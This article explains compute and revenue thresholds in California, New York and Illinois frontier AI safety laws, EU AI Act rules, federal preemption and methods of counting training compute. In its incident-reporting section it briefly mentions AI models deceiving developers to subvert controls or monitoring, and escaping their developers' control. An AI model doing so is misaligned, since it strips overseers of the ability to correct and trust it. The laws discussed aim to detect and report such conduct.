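# Compute and revenue thresholds in AI safety law, and which obligations survive federal preemption

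## What are compute and revenue thresholds, and what is preemption?

A compute threshold applies a law to developers that train an AI model using more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A revenue threshold applies a law to developers based on their yearly revenue. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 combine the two to determine which companies must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It is relevant to all three statutes because bills in Congress, including H.R. 9925, would replace some state rules with a national rule.

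How a state defines the scope of its law also affects how well the law would withstand such a bill. A federal discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on what companies do with finished products. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum expected the draft to affect the three state laws most, and thought a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would be easier to keep.

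### The problem a threshold solves

A safety reporting law has to specify who must report, even though no one yet knows which models are dangerous. *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?*, an Associated Press story published in SecurityWeek in September 2024, described tests for puzzle-solving, logical reasoning and predicting text, but no easy way to tell which systems are capable enough to endanger people. A rule that "developers of dangerous models must test them" would be circular, because developers would have to run the tests to find out whether the rule applied to them.

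Lawmakers use a stand-in for danger that they can measure in advance and that roughly rises with it. In comments from April 2025, the Institute for Law & AI described the aim as a clear, measurable and verifiable threshold that correlates with the risk or benefit at issue. On this view, crossing the threshold does not prove that a model is dangerous. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues for a two-stage system in which regulators monitor and test every model above a compute threshold and restrict only those that do badly on the tests.

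The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted only five to ten American firms building frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It also noted wide disagreement about how to identify the risks and when they will arrive. It argued that regulation's main task, at least for now, may be to reduce that disagreement by letting policymakers and the public see what developers know. This helps explain why so much of the law in this area concerns disclosure, and why it matters so much who must disclose.

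### Four ways to draw the line

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the number of computational operations used to train a model. One operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. American laws count operations on whole numbers ("integer operations") together with operations on numbers that computers store in a form of scientific notation ("floating-point operations", or FLOP). The figure 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, recurs in these laws.

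The compute threshold is a total number of operations. SecurityWeek's copy of the Associated Press story wrongly gave it as operations "per second". The mistake is common because engineers rate chips by operations per second and use nearly the same abbreviation for both.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of a training run that uses 10^26 operations in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second at its peak. Clark assumed that a well-run training job gets 40 percent of that, or 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours, or roughly 10,000 chips running for five months. This would cost $69 million at $2 per chip-hour, which Clark multiplied by 1.5 to account for bugs and failed runs, for a total of $104 million. The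 estimate relies on 2024 prices and one person's assumptions, but it shows that the threshold was meant to cover companies that can spend about $100 million on a training run.

A compute threshold applies to individual models. A developer is covered by the law if at least one of its models exceeds the threshold, regardless of the company's size, so even a very large company has no obligations if all its models stay below it. Heim and Koessler prefer compute to other metrics as a first filter because developers can measure it early, before the model is finished, and outsiders can verify it, but they call it an imperfect proxy for risk.

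The second approach bases the threshold on the company's revenue or its spending on research or computing. SB 53 uses a revenue test for its heavier duties. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page gives the test as more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, counting affiliates. This test applies only to developers that already meet the compute test, so SB 53 is a hybrid.

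A law can also set a threshold based on the number of users. For example, it might cover any chatbot that more than a million people use each month, even if the model cost little to develop and its owner earns little, because a fault could reach all of those users.

Duties based on conduct don't depend on size. A rule requiring anyone who runs a chatbot for children to build in certain protections applies to both a two-person startup and Google. Negligence law, which predates AI and doesn't mention it, also applies to both.

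### Where 10^26 came from

The number entered American law through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its capability. Such a model performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control. A company developing one had to tell the government about its training plans, its protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour.

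A company cannot tell from a definition of that kind whether it qualifies, so the order required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and update them regularly. Until then, reporting would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data such as DNA. At Clark's prices, a training run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, so the lower threshold would have covered university laboratories as well as large companies.

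The order also set a threshold for computing clusters, at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity would take about 11.6 days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations.

According to SecurityWeek, the drafters of these rules chose 10^26 to separate the best existing systems from a more powerful future generation, and no publicly available model exceeded that figure in September 2024. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold at 10^25, which did cover some models already in use. Clark estimated that a 10^25 run would cost about $10 million, including failures, and predicted that Europe would regulate far more companies than it expected. No one had observed models becoming dangerous at either threshold. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but by then the 10^26 figure had spread to the states.

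California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a model would have been covered only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety protocol, build in a way to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care against mass-casualty harms. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further to adapt it) would have become the developer of a new covered model after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million. The bill's campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, presented the $100 million threshold as a way to leave nearly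 all startups with few or no new obligations.

That threshold measured the cost of training a single model, although it looks like a test of the company. The law would probably have covered a firm with no revenue that raised $150 million from investors and spent it all on one large training run.

From 2027, a state agency could reset the compute threshold, but the dollar thresholds changed only with inflation. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states explicitly that the agency could not change them. A model had to exceed both the compute and dollar thresholds, so whichever was harder to meet determined whether it was covered. On Clark's figures, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in a run without failures, so the dollar threshold may have been the stricter one from the start. Cloud customers often paid more than his bulk rate, which would bring the two closer together.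 As computing got cheaper, the gap would have widened, and lowering the compute threshold would not have covered any model that cost less than $100 million to train.

### Newsom's objection

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) framed the dispute as a choice between a threshold based on the cost and number of computations and an evaluation of a system's actual risks regardless of these factors. He objected that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so it would apply the same stringent standards to a large model performing a basic function as to one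 doing something hazardous.

He took the risk seriously, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if it was based on evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

The two complaints imply different changes to the law. If small models can be dangerous, the law should cover more models, as the executive order tried to do with its lower threshold for biological models. SB 1047 had no such tier, and its $100 million threshold would have made one ineffective. The objection about small models therefore seems to me a fair criticism of the bill as written.

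The complaint about use, by contrast, supports lighter treatment of large models in harmless jobs and duties that depend on conduct. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that once a developer has built a dangerous system, nobody can enforce restrictions on what people do with it, let alone on what the system does, so the law has to act during development. This is a serious reply when it comes to the gravest harms, but a much weaker one for something like a biased hiring tool, because the user is an identifiable employer that a state can fine.

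After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group thought training compute might be the "most attractive option" for setting scope. It cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's properties, such as headcount, because they could miss important players. SB 53 then kept the 10^26 threshold, dropped the training-cost test and added a second tier based on company revenue.

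### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, even when their own state's law conflicts with it. Courts decide how far a given federal statute displaces state law by asking what Congress intended. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, where the statute says that it displaces state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer that it does. Implied preemption can be either field preemption or conflict preemption.

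Pesticide labels are an everyday example of express preemption. A federal statute forbids states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, so an insect spray does not need a different label for each state.

Under field preemption, courts can find state law preempted even without an express preemption clause. They do so when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that they conclude Congress left the states no room to regulate. For example, a state cannot write its own safety rules for nuclear reactors, even if it thinks the federal rules are too lax, but it can still regulate the sale of the electricity.

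Conflict preemption arises when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. For example, federal rules in the 1980s let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint while airbag technology spread. When an injured driver sued Honda under state law because her car had no airbag, the Supreme Court held in 2000 that her claim would have frustrated that federal plan.

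A federal rule can be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Federal gift card law is a floor, so states may give shoppers more protection. Federal slaughterhouse law is a ceiling. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down extra California requirements, even though slaughterhouses could have complied with both sets of rules. The Great American AI Act draft would give developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The states could keep their 72-hour deadlines if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

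Congress often adds a savings clause, a provision listing state laws that the statute does not preempt. According to a one-page explainer from Duke University (2022), the effect of a savings clause depends heavily on its wording. Some clauses protect whole categories of state law, while others provide only that obeying the federal rule does not excuse a company from liability under state law.

The airbag case shows that conflict preemption can bar a suit even when the federal statute has a savings clause. The car safety statute's savings clause preserved common-law liability, meaning liability under judge-made law, and the Court relied on it in holding that the statute's express preemption clause did not reach the driver's suit. She still lost because the savings clause gave her no special protection against conflict preemption. Similarly, even if a federal AI statute expressly preserved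 negligence suits, a developer could argue that a particular suit obstructed the federal scheme.

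## Which developers do the laws now on the books cover?

California, New York and Illinois define their terms in almost the same words, so a developer covered by one law will usually be covered by the other two. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gave its effective date as 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment with the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) for the latter date. Illinois's SB 315 passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and until then only California's is in force.

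### Who counts as a frontier developer

All three laws base their definition of a frontier model on the term "foundation model", which means a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer.

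The generality requirement excludes specialised models of any size. A model trained only to design proteins would probably not be covered, even if its training used 10^27 operations. SB 53 therefore doesn't address Newsom's objection that SB 1047 overlooked small, specialised models.

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. California and New York count the computing power that the developer "has used, or intends to use", so a company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer as soon as training begins. Illinois leaves out the words about intention, so a company could argue that a partly trained model hasn't yet passed the threshold. But the Illinois law applies to anyone who "initiates the training" of a frontier model, which suggests the legislature wanted the same result.

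Companies that only use, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that runs its customer service on another company's model has no duties under the RAISE Act.

All three laws use SB 53's $500 million revenue test to decide which frontier developers are large, and all three count affiliates' revenue. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI or from the state whose law applies. An affiliate is a company under common control with the developer, so a ten-person laboratory owned by an oil company with more than $500 million in revenue would be large if it trained a frontier model. The oil company's revenue wouldn't count if it held only a minority stake without control. A developer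 whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes large in January 2027.

New York's law has two further limits. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, though this excludes few models available on the open internet. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. Neither California nor Illinois has a similar exemption for universities.

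### What the laws require

The table below compares the duties in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
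| Frontier model | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Frontier developer | Has trained or begun to train a frontier model, counting compute used or intended | Same | Trains or begins to train a frontier model |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in group revenue in the preceding calendar year | Same | Same |
| **All frontier developers** | | | |
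| Transparency report | By the time of release | Same | Same |
| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining or reasonably believing that one occurred | Within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Whistleblower protection | No retaliation; notice of rights | None | No retaliation; notice of rights |
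| **Large frontier developers only** | | | |
| Frontier AI framework | Publish, follow and review yearly | Same | Same, from 2028 |
| Risk assessments in transparency report | Summaries | Summaries | Machine-readable summaries |
| Risks from internal use | Summary to the state every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Same as New York |
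| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Ownership and contact filing | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Anonymous internal reporting channel | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

The basic transparency report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer could copy most of this from a product page. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators.

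"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that encourages teenagers to harm themselves in separate conversations would fall outside the definition.

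The main safety duty is to publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it handles risks from its internal use of the model. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

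The developer chooses the content of these commitments. None of the three laws sets a level of acceptable risk or forbids the release of a dangerous model, but each penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework. A promise to withhold any model above a stated test score is therefore much easier for the state to enforce than a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards". New York's law may leave slightly less room for vague commitments, because it requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

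### Smaller developers face duties without fines

All three civil penalty provisions apply only to a "large frontier developer". A startup with $100 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations must still publish a transparency report and tell the state about a critical safety incident, but these laws set no civil penalty if it does neither. Each law preserves duties and remedies under other law, so a state might still be able to act against the startup under another law.

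California's whistleblower rules are the main exception, because they apply to any frontier developer regardless of revenue. They protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of them sues over retaliation and shows that protected activity contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. A court can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. Illinois has similar protections for the same group of employees, and it amended its general Whistleblower Act to bar retaliation against any employee who in good faith reports a violation of SB 315.

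### What developers must report as an incident

The definition of an incident probably matters more than the difference between the 15-day and 72-hour reporting deadlines, which has received most of the attention. In all three laws, unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, none of these laws would require the developer to report the theft.

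A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The remaining category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, which the state would presumably already know about.

The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which may be while engineers are still investigating. The duty covers any incident involving the developer's frontier models, wherever it happens, so a company subject to all three laws will in practice have to report within 72 hours.

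Each law lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own, if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. The 15-day deadline in the Great American AI Act draft would match California's, but New York and Illinois could reasonably find it too slow. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits.

### Audits and registration

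Illinois is the first state to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer if that is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no notes.

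The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. The audit is more useful against a developer that publishes an impressive framework and then ignores it, which outsiders would otherwise have trouble discovering. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

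Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, noted that the Illinois law takes effect in two stages. During 2027, a large developer releasing a model must summarise the risk assessments it conducted under its frontier AI framework, although Illinois doesn't require it to have a framework until 2028. This gap should matter little in practice, because California and New York will already require a framework.

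New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that gives the company's names, offices and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company need only list owners of 50 percent or more. The developers share the cost of administering the law.

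A developer that fails to file can be charged $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The state may also be able to seek the much higher civil penalty, since that applies to a failure to transmit a required document.

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The office in charge, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the department's guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the summaries on internal use. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE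 Act* (2026).

### How the RAISE Act changed

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs for its final training run. It also covered models made from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, if the smaller model's own computing cost exceeded $5 million.

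The duties applied to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. The $5 million figure therefore wouldn't have brought in many small companies. A startup that distilled a single model for $6 million would have had a frontier model but fallen $94 million short of the spending test. The distillation rule mostly extended the law to cheaper models from companies it already covered.

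The amendment removed the cost tests and the distillation rule, and replaced them with California's two tiers. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* attributes the revenue test to Hochul's wish for "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The change moves developers in both directions:

- A startup with no revenue that spends $150 million on a run above 10^26 operations would have had every duty under the June 2025 text. Under the amended law it has only the lighter duties, and no fines.
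- A company with $10 billion in revenue that trains a model just above 10^26 operations for $70 million would have escaped the original law. It is now a large frontier developer. Clark's 2024 cost estimate suggests that this case is realistic.
- A large laboratory's distilled model that cost $10 million and took less than 10^26 operations was a frontier model under the original text but is not one now, unless the compute behind the larger model counts towards its total.

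The substance changed more than the scope. The June 2025 bill prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. "Deploying" included the developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. The bill also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, or for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

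Unlike the June 2025 version, the amended law does not ban risky deployment or provide for injunctions, and its maximum penalties are a tenth as large. It also defines incidents more narrowly. The earlier version required a report when the theft of model weights gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured.

However, the amendment also added registration, regular summaries of internal risks and an office with power to write rules. That office can consider requiring more reporting and publication, so developers' duties in New York could grow without another vote of the legislature. The legislature had already dropped other provisions before June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that earlier drafts included third-party audits and whistleblower protections, but the bill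 that passed has neither. Illinois has since enacted both.

### The European Union's presumption

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act places a general-purpose AI model in a stricter category, "systemic risk", if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, but the developer can contest this. The Act has no revenue test. A company with 20 employees and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the three state laws, but in Europe its model would start out in the strictest category for general-purpose models.

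Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will be met. Training runs are planned in advance, so the notice can be due before the model is finished. The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, doesn't present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model is still classified as having systemic risk. American developers have no equivalent procedure, so a harmless model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations remains a frontier model.

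The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model);
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the compute used, or stand-ins such as the cost, duration or energy consumption of training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
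- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end users.

The Commission can bring a small model with alarming test results into the category, which answers part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047. The model must still be general-purpose, so a narrow biological tool could fall outside the European rules as well. The Commission's discretion also makes coverage harder to predict, because a developer can estimate its compute in advance but can't know how the Commission will weigh seven criteria. A designated provider may ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

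The EU AI Act imposes more demanding duties than the American laws. Every provider of a general-purpose model has documentation and copyright duties, with some exceptions for open-source models. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act itself requires mitigation, whereas in the American states the duty depends on what the developer has promised.

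These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

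### Which companies are known to be covered

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two companies named in press reports. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists both among the developers that must register in New York by 1 January 2027, as does Chip Dispatch. In Illinois, a press release from the Illinois Senate Democrats describes the companies subject to SB 315 as developers of advanced models "such as ChatGPT and Claude", which are OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. These descriptions come from journalists and supporters of SB 315, and don't give a compute figure for any model.

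Official lists should improve on this. New York and Illinois must each publish the names of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, and the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. If the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 count of five to ten American frontier firms is still about right, the state lists will be short. They won't include smaller frontier developers, which don't have to file.

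California has no registration requirement, so the public has to infer who is covered from what companies publish. A published framework is weak evidence of coverage, because the legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted the practice voluntarily. A transparency report doesn't establish coverage either, since none of the three states requires it to include how much compute the developer used. New York's office can decide what information the disclosure statement must contain, so it could ask for the compute figure. Otherwise, a company that concludes it is below 10^26 operations can choose not to file, and the state would need some other reason to check.

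## How is training compute counted?

A company near 10^26 operations has to determine for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. It can calculate the figure from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips it used and how long they ran. Both formulas are simple multiplication, but deciding which computation to include is harder. The American laws address that question in a sentence, while the European Commission has published several pages of guidance.

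### Counting the arithmetic

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, the model makes a forward pass to predict what comes next, and a backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a large public database of AI models, puts the forward pass at about two operations per connection and the backward pass at twice that. Together they take about six operations per parameter for each token:

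Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token counts every time the model trains on it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model that trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion.

Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of the network for each token, so the formula should include only the active parameters. A model with 49 billion active parameters needs 6 × 49 billion, or 294 billion, operations per token. It passes 10^25 operations at about 34 trillion tokens and 10^26 at about 340 trillion. If the same model had a trillion parameters in total, using that number by mistake would make the answer about 20 times too high. The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but the Commission offers it only for dense models, in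 which every parameter is active.

### Counting the hardware

Clark's cost estimate relied on the second method, which starts from the chips:

Training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. The Commission gives the example of an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. If each chip has a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and utilisation is assumed to be 50 percent, the training run uses about 10^23 operations.

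The same formula gives a rough figure for GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30 to 50 percent, which would mean GPT-4 took between 1.7 × 10^25 and 3.2 × 10^25 operations. If the leak is right, GPT-4 is above the European threshold and well below the American one across this range.

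Utilisation is harder to estimate for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent utilisation for ordinary training. For reinforcement learning, its main text gives 5 to 20 percent and its appendix 1 to 10 percent. An outsider who knew exactly how many chips a company had used for reinforcement learning could still misjudge the number of operations severalfold.

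Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. The Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, about half the low-precision figure in Clark's cost estimate. The guidelines count a low-precision operation the same as any other, so a developer that switches to lower precision can reach the threshold in fewer chip-hours.

The European Commission lets providers choose either method, or another one, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent and document their assumptions. SB 53 and H.R. 9925 prescribe no method and no margin of error. A developer could honestly estimate 9 × 10^25 for a run that took 1.1 × 10^26 and conclude that neither applied to it.

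### What belongs in the total

SB 53 and H.R. 9925 both count compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. SB 53 also counts compute used for "other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), while H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts any "other substantial modification".

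The Commission counts training compute in two ways. For the 10^25 threshold, providers should generally include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For the 10^23 threshold, described below, they include only compute that directly updates the model's parameters. The table uses the first count.

| | SB 53 | H.R. 9925 | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Included | Included | Included, but not the training of separate reward models |
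| Failed experiments | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included if the data is private, excluded if it is public |
| Training the larger model used for distillation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Merged models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Compute behind all the merged weights included |
| Fine-tuning by the original developer | Included | Included | Included |
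| Fine-tuning by another company | Counts the compute that company used | Unclear | Makes that company a provider above one-third of the original compute |

Compute left blank in the two American columns may still count, because both texts define the total by what it *includes*. A regulator could also argue that "computing for the original training run" covers preparation for the run, such as generating the training data. I think the narrower reading is more natural, since the specific training stages listed in both texts don't include preparing data, but no court has decided the question.

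H.R. 9925 also defines "substantial modification" in a way that doesn't fit its counting rule. The bill defines the term as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Releasing weights uses no training compute. The definition also assumes the model is a frontier model, which the counting rule is supposed to determine. The drafters seem to have written the definition for the bill's disclosure rules and then reused the phrase in the counting rule. The bill would require the Commerce Department to issue criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days, which could resolve the problem.

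All three texts count reinforcement learning, but the six-operations formula doesn't fit it well. Suppose the model with 49 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of attempted answers. Generating them takes only forward passes, or about 10^24 operations. Training on all of them takes another 2.9 × 10^24, but training on the best tenth takes only 2.9 × 10^23. A developer that trains on the best tenth and counts only those tokens would leave out most of the compute it used. The Commission's rules on synthetic data suggest that the discarded attempts would count too.

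The Commission doesn't count experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something, or safety tests and other evaluations. This leaves out most of what AI companies spend on research computing. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese companies, over roughly the following year. These estimates have wide error margins and measure spending rather than operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations. The exclusion still seems right for a threshold that applies to individual models, because one experiment can inform several models and there is no sensible way to divide its compute among them.

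If a developer privately generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. It doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public text.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that distillation is a special case of synthetic data generation. Under the Commission's rules, the smaller model's total therefore includes the compute used to generate private training data with the stronger model, but not the compute used to train the stronger model.

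The second amount can be tiny. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each exchange was 10,000 tokens long and Claude used 500 billion active parameters, both generous assumptions, generating the exchanges took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, or 1.3 percent of the European threshold. A company can acquire some of the abilities of a model that took a great deal of compute to train while adding almost nothing to its own count. The American texts don't mention distillation, and a new model trained on another model's output doesn't seem to be a "modification" of that model.

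In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a provider's further development of a model after the large initial training run as part of the same model's life cycle, and mentions distillation as one technique that makes models hard to tell apart. If a company distills a small model from its own covered model, the small model might therefore be covered as a version of the original, while a competitor's distilled copy would be covered only if it passed the threshold by itself.

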